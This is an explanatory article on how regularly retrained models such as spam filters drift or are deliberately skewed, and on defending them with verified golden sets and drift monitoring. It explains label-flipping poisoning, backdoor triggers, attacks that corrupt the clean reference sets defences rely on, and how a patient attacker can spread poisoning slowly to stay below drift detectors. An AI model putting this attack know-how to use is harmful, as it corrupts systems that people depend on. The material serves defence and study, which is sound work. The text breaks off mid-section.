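# Monitoring and verified retraining as defences against gradual model skew

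## What gradual model skew is and how retraining lets it in

Gradual model skew is a slow shift in what a machine-learning model has learned, caused by a change in its training data. It affects models that operators regularly retrain on fresh data, such as spam filters, fraud detectors, credit-scoring models and recommendation systems. Skew can happen by accident as the people and events behind the data change. It can also be deliberate, because anyone who can influence the fresh data can influence the next version of the model. The two standard defences are monitoring and verified retraining. Monitoring means watching the model's performance and data while it is in use. Verified retraining means training new versions only on data whose origin, integrity and labels someone has checked in a way that the model's users cannot influence.

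A useful running example is a spam filter, a classifier that labels each message as spam or legitimate. Its operator trains a first version on correctly labelled messages, puts it into service and collects new messages as they arrive. Users supply many of the new labels by clicking "not spam" on wanted messages in the spam folder and reporting spam that reaches the inbox. After a few weeks the operator adds the newly labelled messages to the training set, drops the oldest ones, trains a new version and replaces the old version with it. Each such round is a retraining cycle. Some operators retrain on a schedule, while others wait for a monitoring alert. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that an alert may also lead to an investigation or to repairs in the data pipeline.

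### How biased reports move the boundary

Every classifier has a decision boundary, which separates the inputs it puts in one class from those it puts in the other. A toy spam filter with invented numbers shows how reports can move this boundary. Suppose the filter looks only at a suspicion score x from 0 to 10, and messages are spread evenly over that scale. A share x/10 of the messages with score x really is spam, so none are spam at 0, half are at 5, and all are at 10. The filter blocks a message when more than half of the training messages with the same score are labelled "spam", so with correct labels the boundary is at 5.

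Now a spammer opens a large number of accounts, sends spam to them and has them vouch for it as "not spam". If a share f of the spam in the training set ends up with the wrong label, the share labelled "spam" at score x falls from x/10 to (1 − f)x/10. The new boundary is the point where that share equals one half:

x* = 5 / (1 − f)

Say the training set holds the latest five months of mail, and each monthly retraining swaps the oldest month for the newest. The spammer's accounts mislabel 40% of each new month's spam, so f grows by 8 percentage points per cycle.

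| Retraining cycle | Mislabelled share of spam in the training set | Boundary | Share of spam that reaches inboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 5.0 | 25% |
| 1 | 8% | 5.4 | 30% |
| 2 | 16% | 6.0 | 35% |
| 3 | 24% | 6.6 | 43% |
| 4 | 32% | 7.4 | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 8.3 | 69% |

The spammer does the same thing every month and never touches the model or the training code. The boundary moves because the operator keeps retraining on mislabelled data. After the first cycle, the filter lets through only about 5 points more spam than before, which an operator could easily put down to a bad month. The boundary stops moving after the fifth cycle, because every month in the training window then contains the same share of mislabelled messages. To move it further, the spammer has to mislabel a larger share, and at 50% the boundary reaches 10 and the filter blocks nothing. Real filters weigh many signals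 and real operators don't trust every report, so actual shifts are messier, but the mechanism is the same.

### Kinds of drift

Drift is any change over time in the data that a deployed model meets, whatever the cause. To sort the kinds of drift, write x for the features of a message and y for its correct label. The joint distribution of the two splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

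Each kind of drift is a change in one of these parts between a time t and a later time t + w. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), a survey of drift detectors, gives the formulas:

- Drift in inputs: Pₜ(x) ≠ Pₜ₊w(x). The mix of messages changes, for instance when mail about taxes piles up before a filing deadline. Other names are covariate shift and data drift.
- Drift in class proportions: Pₜ(y) ≠ Pₜ₊w(y). Spam grows from half of all mail to two thirds. Other names are label shift and prior-probability shift.
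- Concept drift: Pₜ(y|x) ≠ Pₜ₊w(y|x). The same message now deserves a different label, for instance because criminals have taken over a file-sharing site that used to be harmless.

Papers define "concept drift" differently. Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, reserve the term for cases where P(x) stays the same. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, apply it to any change in P(x, y). *Frouros* (2022), which presents a software library for drift detection, defines it as a change in P(y|x), with or without a change in P(x). This last definition is the most practical because the kinds of drift seldom occur alone. According to the survey, a change in any one of these distributions brings a change in at least one other.

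In the toy filter, the messages do not change, so P(x) stays the same. The share labelled "spam" falls at every score above zero, and from 50% to 30% across the whole training set. In the data, this looks like concept drift together with drift in class proportions, but the relation between messages and their correct labels has not changed. Retraining is the right response to real concept drift but the wrong one to false labels, and the training set alone may look the same in both cases.

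Drift also differs in speed. *CaDrift* (2026) describes abrupt drift, which happens in a single step; gradual drift, in which the old and new distributions coexist before the new one takes over; and incremental drift, which is a slight change at every step. Slow skew can follow either of the last two patterns, but it can also start from an abrupt change. In the toy example, the new labels go bad all at once in the first month, and the five-month window spreads the effect over a series of small steps.

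### Data poisoning and the Gmail attempts

Data poisoning means deliberately placing or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. When the adversary can change only the labels, as the toy spammer does, the attack is called label flipping. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. An early attack on spam filters, by Nelson and colleagues, worked in the opposite direction to the toy example. They wrote spam full of words that are common in legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages too.

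Model skewing is the type of poisoning that matters most for retrained models. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by a Google security researcher, calls it the most common type seen in practice. The attacker pollutes the training data so that the boundary between good and bad inputs shifts in the attacker's favour. In Bursztein's example, some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as not spam. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them shifted the filter, so the case is good evidence that attackers know about the feedback channel and find it worth their effort, but weaker evidence of how well they succeed.

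The Gmail attempts were also large, which made them conspicuous. Speed is a common clue for telling an attack from ordinary drift. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises that slow changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to come from an attacker. That is sensible for mass reporting, but it is a poor guide to an attacker who spreads the same reports over a year, which an attacker could learn to do from the guidance itself.

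Model skew is easy to confuse with training-serving skew, which is a mismatch between the pipeline that prepares training data and the one that feeds the live model. For example, if the training data records distances in miles and the live system supplies kilometres, the model gives wrong answers from its first day in service, and engineers have to fix the code. Model skew can occur even when both pipelines work perfectly, because the data passing through them moves each new version slightly further from the intended behaviour.

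### OWASP's entry on model skewing

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an open community that publishes security guidance, gave model skewing its own entry, ML08, in its *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (2023), which it still marks as a draft. The entry defines skewing as an attack in which someone "manipulates the distribution of the training data" to make the model behave in an undesirable way. This is nearly word for word the definition of data poisoning in entry ML02, with "distribution" added. Bursztein treats skewing as a type of poisoning, which seems tidier.

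In the ML08 scenario, a bank uses a model to predict whether loan applicants are creditworthy. An attacker who wants a loan sends the system false feedback indicating that the bank has approved high-risk applicants in the past. The bank updates its training data with this feedback, and the retrained model becomes more likely to approve the attacker. OWASP rates this attack as easy to exploit and difficult to detect, since the skew may not show up in testing.

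OWASP lists six countermeasures:

- Restrict access to the training system and its feedback loops, and log all activity there.
- Verify that feedback data is authentic, for example with digital signatures and checksums.
- Clean and validate feedback before it enters the training data.
- Run anomaly detection on the feedback.
- Monitor the model's performance continuously, comparing its predictions with actual outcomes.
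- Retrain the model regularly on updated and verified data.

The pair "monitor performance" and "retrain on verified data" comes from the last two. Both leave important details unspecified. Monitoring needs actual outcomes to compare with, and for a spam filter those outcomes come largely from the same users who send the reports. OWASP does not define "verified" data. A digital signature can prove that a report came from a certain account and was not altered on the way, but not that the report is honest, and clicks from a spammer's accounts are authentic in this sense. A useful definition of verified data therefore has to cover the labels as well as the origin. Bursztein's advice includes a golden set, a fixed collection of checked test cases that every new version must handle correctly before release.

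### Three ways in

User feedback is the most exposed route. Operators depend on it because many tasks do not produce correct labels by themselves. *data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022) gives the example of ranking a news feed, where the operator cannot tell whether a ranking was right until users get a like button. Anyone who can open an account can then supply labels. OWASP's *Development-time threats* describes fake accounts that post positive reviews so that a recommendation system promotes certain products. Attackers can also use feedback against legitimate content. Bursztein recounts how a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push down the CNN app in the app stores.

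A second route is data that the operator takes from outside, such as public datasets, websites and sensors. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and change what the next download contains. According to the NSA guidance, buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively costs roughly $1,000 in many instances, and as little as $60 for one dataset. The guidance also warns about Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots at known times twice a month. An attacker can edit pages just before a snapshot, too late for editors to undo the changes first, and could poison as much as 6.5% of the encyclopedia this way.

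NIST describes a version of the same problem in factories. Operators often retrain the systems that detect attacks on industrial equipment, because sensor readings drift as a plant runs. An attacker can exploit this retraining by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors, so that the detector learns to treat them as normal and misses the real attack later.

The third route is the model's own outputs, which can skew it without any attacker. Once the toy filter's boundary has moved from 5 to 5.4, spam with a score of 5.2 lands in inboxes. Many people delete such messages without reporting them. If the operator counts unreported mail as legitimate, those messages enter the next training set with the wrong label, and retraining reinforces the filter's mistake. Similarly, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so a group that the model wrongly rejects never produces the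 repayment records that would correct it.

### Why not stop retraining

An operator could avoid the skew that retraining lets in by training one good model on checked data and leaving it alone, but a frozen model decays. The NSA guidance calls this decay natural and expected, and warns that small losses can compound if nobody updates the model.

Lee and colleagues measured the decay in a setting with no attacker. They studied models that predict whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly, using data from an online learning platform for the five school years from 2019–2020 to 2023–2024. They trained each model on a sample of 50,000 assignments from one year and tested it on later years. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every model got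 worse as its training data aged, but the size of the drop varied widely, so how long a frozen model stays usable depends a great deal on the model. The most stable model, with about 2,000 adjustable parameters, lost around 0.03. The largest, with over 12 million, lost around 0.17, which is a big drop because the useful range is only 0.5 wide. The pace may not be typical, since the period includes the pandemic, and the most stable model seemed to level off after three or four years.

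Data also shifts because adversaries adapt to evade detection, which is easier when the detector is never updated. *GCC-Spam* (2025) notes that filters become less effective as spammers change their tactics, and Fernando and Komninos make the same point about phishing, where the number of phishing websites roughly doubled between 2020 and 2023. According to *Trident* (2026), malware authors often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools and revise them until nothing raises an alarm.

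So operators retrain, and the common advice is to automate retraining. SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, part of a catalogue of engineering practices, argues that without an automatic loop, drift goes unaddressed until a person steps in, often too late. But an automatic loop also removes the person who might have questioned a sudden rise in the number of accounts that like pill advertisements.

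Concept drift makes the choice especially difficult. Fernando and Komninos observe that when P(y|x) changes, the operator has to rebuild the model but may not have enough new data to do it well. They suggest combining old and new data with different weights. The more weight the operator gives to a small amount of new data, the faster the model adapts, and the fewer false labels an attacker needs to skew it. *Trident* reports that the predominant approach in malware detection is to have experts periodically label selected new samples and retrain on those. This keeps attackers from supplying the labels, but every cycle takes expert time.

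## Building a verified reference set

Both defences need data that the operator can trust. Monitoring compares the model's answers with correct ones, and verified retraining needs a standard for accepting or rejecting new data. "Verified" can mean that nobody has altered the data since collection, that the data comes from a known source, or that its labels are right. Operators can check integrity and origin with well-understood tools, but labels, which matter most for skew, are harder to check.

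### Integrity and origin

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different code. An operator who records the hash of each message on arrival can recompute it before training and discard any message whose hash has changed. This check fails if an intruder can rewrite both the message and the recorded hash, so operators also use digital signatures. The person or system that creates a record signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

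The NSA guidance recommends both, together with a provenance database that logs where each item came from and what has happened to it since. The database should be append-only, so that a correction becomes a new signed entry and the old one stays visible. If someone crops an image, for example, the cropped version gets a separate entry with a note of the change. The operator checks the database's certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the operator aborts the run and audits the whole database.

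For datasets that are lists of web addresses, the guidance recommends that curators publish a hash of the content at each address. Users then discard any download that does not match its hash. This stops the attack through expired domains if the content was sound when the curator hashed it. Data crawled straight from the web has no original version to hash, so the guidance suggests looking for consensus, for instance by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites.

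Hashing and signing a record doesn't show that its label is right. If a spammer clicks "not spam" on a pill advertisement, the mail server can hash and sign an accurate record of the click, but the training set will still list the advertisement as legitimate mail.

| Claim | How an operator can check it | The spammer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered since collection | Hashes, signatures, append-only storage | Passes |
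| From a known source | Signatures, provenance log | Passes |
| Correctly labelled | A person outside the feedback channel reads the message | Fails |

In the toy filter, all the false reports could pass the integrity and origin checks, and the boundary would still move from 5 to 8.3. The guidance acknowledges a similar limit for signed metadata on images and video, which does not by itself show whether the content is true. It also calls filtering malicious data from large training sets "a best-effort endeavor". Integrity checks are still necessary, because without them an attacker could skip the false reports and edit the reference data directly.

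### Choosing the cases

According to Bursztein, a golden set should ideally contain both known attacks and normal content representative of what the system handles. The attacks can come from past incidents. The safest source of normal content is a random sample of live traffic, because then nobody outside the operator decides which cases go in. For a spam filter, the sample has to include blocked messages as well as delivered ones. A sample of the inbox alone would miss all the legitimate mail that the filter wrongly blocks.

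User reports are a poor substitute for sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its rules. The system draws a fresh sample of viewed content every day and has run for over a year. Its estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because many people do not report harmful content, especially content they went looking for.

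Plain random sampling has a drawback when the interesting cases are rare, since most of the labelling effort goes into ordinary content. Pinterest therefore gives content with many views and a high risk score a better chance of selection, and corrects for this afterwards. If item i has Cᵢ views and selection probability pᵢ, and Yᵢ is 1 when the item breaks the rules and 0 otherwise, the estimated share of violating views is

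Σ(CᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ / pᵢ)

where the sums run over the sampled items. An item that was twice as likely to enter the sample counts half as much. The risk scores come from Pinterest's own models, which might seem to let a skewed model choose its own test. But every item keeps some chance of selection, and items with low scores count for more when they do turn up. As Dobi and colleagues note, a worsening risk model tends to make the estimate less precise rather than biased. The same formula works for a spam filter's error rate if each message counts as one view and Y marks the filter's mistakes.

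Operators can also select examples for variety. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes the golden set that Pinterest uses to judge its moderators and models. A program sorts images into 256 broad visual clusters, and the share of clusters that appear in the set measures its coverage. A model estimates how likely each candidate is to resemble what the set already contains, and experts review the least likely candidates first. Some candidates come from user reports, so users can influence which cases are considered. Because users don't influence the labels, the risk is much smaller than that of training on the reports themselves.

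### Labelling without the feedback channel

The people who label the golden set should not rely on user reports, and they should not see the model's answer before giving their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when they do. They asked 410 people to mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from a large language model. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People also adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. When the researchers graded the language model against these labels, its measured performance went up.

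This is the worst kind of error when monitoring for skew, because a golden set that copies the model's mistakes cannot reveal them. The themes were a matter of interpretation, so the effect is probably weaker for an obvious pill advertisement. But a shifting boundary affects borderline messages first, and a suggestion can change how an annotator labels those. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a multilingual text labelling project with a simple remedy, in which annotators see the model's output only after recording their first judgement.

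Expert labels are expensive, so Pinterest uses them mainly to check cheaper ones. A language model labels the daily sample, and specialists label a smaller set to measure how often the model is wrong. Dobi and colleagues report that this cut labelling costs by more than a factor of ten. In the benchmark by Tian and colleagues, language models did about as well as one non-expert but not as well as the specialists. Agreement between labellers is useful evidence but not enough, because high agreement with low accuracy means labellers are making the same mistake, perhaps because they misread the same rule.

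Even honest labelling mistakes can look like skew. If θ is the true rate of some event, r the chance that labelling detects it when it is there, and f the chance that labelling reports it when it is not, then Dobi and colleagues give the measured rate as

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose a filter makes the wrong decision on 5% of messages, and labellers independently mislabel 2% of messages at random. The measured error rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.8%. If the operator replaces a perfect labelling team with this one, the measured error rate rises by 1.8 percentage points even though the filter hasn't changed. The problem is more severe for rare events. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and labellers wrongly flag 0.1% of the other views, about half of the views labelled as violations are mislabelled. An operator can have experts relabel a random part of the sample to estimate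 how often labellers miss real cases and how often they flag false ones, and then use those estimates to calculate the true rate.

### Secrecy and renewal

An attacker who knows what is in the golden set can skew the model where the set has no cases. If all the spam in the toy filter's golden set scored above 9, the boundary could move from 5 to 8.3 without any new failures. Random sampling helps keep the set secret, since the sender of a message does not know whether the operator picked it. The operator should also keep golden cases and close copies out of the training data, or a new version may memorise the answers. The NSA guidance likewise calls for training and evaluation sets that do not overlap.

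A golden set can also become less reliable if the operator's own staff use it too much. Pinterest's engineers repeatedly revise the instructions for their language models and test them against the golden set. This is efficient, but after many rounds the instructions may fit the peculiarities of those cases. Engineers can avoid this by reserving a separate part of the set for release decisions only.

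The set also goes out of date, because traffic changes and concept drift can make old labels wrong, as when criminals take over a harmless file-sharing site. Pinterest adds newly labelled cases on a regular schedule and publishes each edition of its golden set as a version that nobody can edit. It ties each label to the version of the rules in force when the expert made it, so that a change in the rules isn't mistaken for a labelling error.

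Keeping the old edition lets the operator separate changes in the model from changes in the traffic. Suppose the old and new versions of a filter have these error rates, which are invented for illustration:

| | Old golden set | New golden set |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 8% |
| New model | 7% | 6% |

With only the new set, the operator would see an improvement from 8% to 6%. The old set shows that the new model has also become worse at cases the old one handled well. This may be harmless if those cases have disappeared from live traffic or their labels are out of date, but otherwise it is a possible sign of skew. Experts can check by relabelling the cases the new model gets wrong, without seeing the earlier labels. If the operator overwrote the old set at each renewal, there would be nothing to relabel, and a slow change in the labelling standard could also go unnoticed.

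### How many cases

A golden set has to be large enough to tell a real change from chance. The usual calculation starts with a known error rate p₀ and a higher rate p₁ that the operator wants to notice. On N randomly chosen cases, the observed error rate varies around p₀ with a standard deviation of √(p₀(1 − p₀)/N). A two-sided test at the 5% level raises a flag when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard deviations from p₀ in either direction. To have an 80% chance of a flag when the true rate is p₁, that rate must lie another 0.84 of its own standard deviations beyond the threshold. Solving for N gives the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of an online statistics handbook:

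N ≥ [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%, the numerator is 0.427 + 0.215 = 0.642. Dividing by 0.02 and squaring gives about 1,030 verified cases. In a set that size, the operator would expect 51 or 52 errors at the old rate and 72 at the new one, and would flag a change at 66. For a rise from 5% to 5.5%, the numerator hardly changes but the denominator is four times smaller, so the operator needs about 15,300 cases. NIST also gives a small correction for errors coming in whole numbers, which adds 50 cases to the smaller figure and 200 to the larger.

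| Rise in error rate to be noticed | Verified cases needed | Random messages needed to get that many from a group with 2% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 185 | 9,200 |
| 5% to 7% | 1,030 | 51,500 |
| 5% to 6% | 3,930 | 197,000 |
| 5% to 5.5% | 15,300 | 766,000 |

These figures apply only if the 5% baseline is known exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from a second sample, detecting a rise to 7% takes roughly 2,200 cases in each.

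If gradual skew adds half a percentage point of error in each retraining cycle, a set of 1,030 cases has only about a 12% chance of raising a flag after the first cycle. After four cycles the error has risen by two points and the chance is 80%, but only if the operator still compares with the original 5% error rate. An operator who compares each version with the one before is looking for a half-point change every time, and needs a larger set to detect it.

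The last column of the table shows why small groups need separate treatment. If 2% of the messages a spam filter handles are in Welsh, a random sample of 1,030 messages contains about 21 Welsh ones. The error rate on Welsh mail would then have to rise from 5% to about 25% before the operator had an 80% chance of noticing. That rise would move the overall error rate only from 5% to 5.4%, and the operator would need more than 20,000 cases to notice the change.

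Oversampling solves most of the problem. The operator can draw 1,030 Welsh messages and 1,030 others, and test each group separately. To estimate the overall error rate, the operator must then weight the Welsh result at 2% and the other at 98%. If the error rates were 20% and 5%, the correct overall figure would be 5.3%, whereas a plain average would give 12.5%. The overall estimate is less precise than one from a random sample of the same size. By a standard measure of effective sample size, which Pinterest also uses, it is about as precise as an estimate from 1,070 random labels.

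Very rare cases are hard to measure by sampling. Meta, the owner of Facebook, can give only an upper limit for violations that people seldom see, because a precise figure would take a very large sample. Labelling capacity also limits how often an operator can check new data and retrain.

### How fragile the trust is

A few wrong labels do limited harm if the reference set is used only for testing. If 1% of its labels are wrong, the measured error rate is off by at most one percentage point. But the harm can be much greater in the many automatic defences against poisoning that judge all other data against a small set of supposedly clean examples, which researchers call a base set.

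*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five such defences on image classifiers by adding poisoned examples to the base set. Four of the five defend against backdoors, a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The fifth, MW-Net, trains on data with randomly wrong labels and uses the base set to set the weight of each example.

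| Defence and measure | Poisoned share of base set | Result with clean base set | Result with poisoned base set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: poisoned images caught | 1% | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD: AUC for spotting backdoored models | 1% | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse: attacks that still succeed | 3% | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU: attacks that still succeed | 0.8% | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net: accuracy of the trained model | 20% | 91.2% | 81.8% |

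A single bad image among 100 made the frequency detector useless. The paper's abstract describes a dramatic deterioration with less than 1% of the base set poisoned, but in this experiment only I-BAU had less than 1% poisoned. MW-Net, the closest match to false spam reports, held up best. Even with a fifth of its base set mislabelled, accuracy stayed well above the 70% that the model reached with no defence.

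Zeng and colleagues also tested whether people could find poisoned data by inspecting the base set. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 small images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, and poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack. They recruited 48 professional annotators from three labelling companies and assigned three to each set, so nobody checked more than one. The annotators caught about 92% of the poisoned images when the attack had changed only the labels, and about 89% when it had changed both the label and the image. But when the attack had altered the image slightly and left the label intact, they missed over 86%, which is little better than guessing. Five of the 16 attacks were of this kind, so that figure comes from 15 annotators and one collection of tiny images.

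For a spam filter, these results are fairly encouraging about false reports, since a person who reads a pill advertisement can usually tell what it is. But missing 8% of the mislabelled images left about 1% of each accepted set poisoned, which was enough for some of the defences to fail. The results are much less encouraging about attacks like the early one in which spammers filled their messages with words from legitimate mail. Those messages really were spam, so an expert who confirmed the label would have let the poison through.

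Meta-Sift, a method proposed by Zeng and colleagues, automatically extracts a clean base set from poisoned data. It looks for a split of the data where a model trained on one part makes the largest possible errors on the other. Since poisoned examples differ from clean ones, this split should leave the poisoned examples out of the training part. Trying every split is impossible, so a small network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. The method repeats this several times, averages the weights and keeps the examples with the highest averages. On CIFAR-10 it selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, under all 12 attacks tested, while older automatic methods often did worse than picking at random.

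Meta-Sift assumes that most of the data is clean and that the poison stands out from it. A patient attacker could try to violate both assumptions. Because it favours examples that are easy to predict from the rest of the data, it may also leave out unusual but genuine cases, such as the Welsh messages. Its output does not count as verified in the sense used here, because outsiders supplied the data it selects from.

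Later work suggests that a contaminated base set harms some defences more than others. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect backdoored inputs by measuring how closely the model's behaviour on an input is linked to its behaviour on trusted examples. They tested contamination of the trusted set for one attack on CIFAR-10. When 5% of the set carried the attack's own trigger, the AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when they averaged over all trusted examples, and from 0.997 to 0.878 when they used only the best-matching class. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference. For this single attack, performance declined gradually rather than collapsing.

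Most new defences still start from clean examples. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report catching more than 99.5% of poisoned images on average with 30 clean references per class. A task with 100 classes would therefore need 3,000 trusted images. Other defences try to relax this requirement. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) looks for a small benign subset that covers the information in the clean data, without trying to recover every clean example. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) use clean examples alongside ones that experts have confirmed as poisoned.

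## Choosing what to monitor: errors, outputs, inputs and group differences

Once an operator has a golden set, the most direct thing to monitor is the model's error rate on it. But experts can label only a limited number of cases, and labels often arrive late, so operators also monitor quantities that need no labels, such as the share of messages a filter blocks or the words those messages contain. These are easy to measure and available immediately, but a change in them doesn't always mean the model has got worse.

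The toy spam filter shows how differently these measurements can respond to the same attack. The table covers the five retraining cycles of false "not spam" reports discussed earlier.

| Retraining cycle | Spam delivered | Legitimate mail blocked | Overall error rate | Share of all mail blocked | Error rate estimated without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25.0% | 50% | 25.0% |
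| 1 | 30% | 21% | 25.2% | 46% | 26.8% |
| 2 | 35% | 16% | 25.9% | 40% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 43% | 12% | 27.5% | 34% | 29.1% |
| 4 | 54% | 7% | 30.5% | 26% | 29.2% |
| 5 | 69% | 3% | 36.1% | 17% | 28.3% |

The inputs have no column because they stay the same throughout.

### Error rates on labelled cases

The overall error rate hardly changes at first. After two cycles it has risen by less than one percentage point, although the filter delivers 35% of spam instead of 25%, because the filter also blocks less legitimate mail. The same can happen with real models, since training places the boundary close to where total errors are lowest, and small movements around a minimum change the total very little.

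Operators can avoid this problem by tracking the two kinds of error separately. A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is spam that it delivers. With TP and TN for the numbers of correctly blocked and correctly delivered messages, and FP and FN for the two kinds of error, the rates are

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

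Calibration is also worth tracking. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 80% of the messages to which it gives an 80% chance of being spam are spam. AUC cannot reveal a loss of calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks cases. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment, while the models stayed unchanged. For a system that predicted which patients would need intensive care within 24 hours, AUC was 0.82 at validation, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 afterwards. Its calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower when the predictions are too extreme, fell much sooner, from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71. A system for predicting sepsis followed the same pattern. But a system based on medical scans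 lost more in AUC, from 0.86 to 0.79, and its slope fell only from 1.03 to 0.89, so neither measure can replace the other.

All these measures need labels, which can arrive late. In Kopanitsa's study, the shortest delay was one to three days, for intensive care transfers, and the longest was two to eight weeks, for confirmed diagnoses. An operator who retrains every month could release two new versions before learning how the first one performed. Kopanitsa found that missing inputs and late data gave earlier warning, since both tended to increase before or alongside the loss of calibration. Changes in patient demographics had little association with that loss. These are correlations from a single organisation, but missing inputs are easy enough to count that they are worth monitoring anyway.

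User feedback arrives faster than expert labels but is less trustworthy, even when nobody is attacking. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray tools at two UK hospital trusts. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the tools' findings over ten sessions. Agreement stayed level at one trust, but at the other the fitted model implies that it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. An operator who counted acceptance as correctness would have recorded an improvement, although the tools had not changed. The readers may have learned when to trust the tools, or they may have stopped checking carefully. The study had no independent labels to distinguish these explanations, and the trend itself is uncertain because each trust had only four readers.

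Some systems remove the people who would have noticed mistakes. When AI reports normal X-rays by itself, no radiologist reads them, so hospitals can no longer audit disagreements between the two. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI calls normal, just as a golden set for spam has to include blocked mail.

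### The distribution of outputs

The model's outputs are available as soon as it makes a decision. A common way to compare them with past outputs is the population stability index (PSI). The operator sorts the outputs into bins, such as "blocked" and "delivered" or ten ranges of a score. If bin i held a share rᵢ of cases in the reference window and holds a share cᵢ now, then

PSI = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ) ln(cᵢ / rᵢ)

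Each term in the PSI multiplies the change in a bin's share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old one. Both factors have the same sign, so every term is zero or positive and changes in different bins cannot cancel. A PSI of zero means the shares are identical.

Suppose a filter used to deliver half of all messages and block half, and now delivers 55% and blocks 45%. The delivered messages contribute 0.05 × ln(1.1) = 0.0048 to the PSI and the blocked messages contribute −0.05 × ln(0.9) = 0.0053, for a total of about 0.01. The customary warning level is 0.1. In the toy example, the PSI relative to the original filter is 0.008 after the first cycle and 0.04 after the second. It only just passes 0.1 after the third, when 43% of spam gets through. If the operator compares each version with the one before, the PSI never reaches 0.1.

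PSI measures the size of a change without accounting for sample size. With 10,000 messages in each period, a move from 50/50 to 55/45 is about seven standard deviations, far beyond chance, but the PSI is only 0.01. Two samples of 200 messages, sorted into ten equally common bins, have an average PSI of about 0.09 even if nothing has changed. A fixed warning level therefore makes little sense without a fixed sample size.

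The larger limitation is that a change in outputs can have several causes. The filter blocks more mail if spammers send more spam, and less if retraining has skewed the boundary. An operator can separate these causes by running the old and new versions of the filter on the same messages, since any difference must then come from the model. Output monitoring also misses errors that offset each other. If an attacker gets 100 extra spam messages delivered and 100 extra legitimate ones blocked, the share of blocked mail stays the same.

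### The distribution of inputs

PSI works for inputs too, but the result depends on how the operator chooses the bins. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic avoids this choice. For any value x of a numerical feature, let F_ref(x) be the share of reference cases at or below x, and F_cur(x) the same share for current cases. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = maxₓ |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)|

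If 60% of last month's messages contained at most two links and 52% of this month's do, the gap at two links is 0.08, which is D if no other number of links gives a bigger gap.

Operators usually run such a test on each feature separately, so they can easily see which one has changed. But Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that tests of this kind ignore changes in correlation. Suppose half of all messages contain the word "invoice", half have an attachment, and the two are unrelated. A quarter of messages then have both. If later every message with the word has an attachment, and no other message does, the share with both doubles to a half. Each feature still appears in half of messages, so single-feature tests detect no change.

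Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead of single features. It needs a kernel, which is a function k that gives a high value to similar cases and a low value to dissimilar ones. If x and x′ are random cases from the reference data, and y and y′ are random cases from the current data, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

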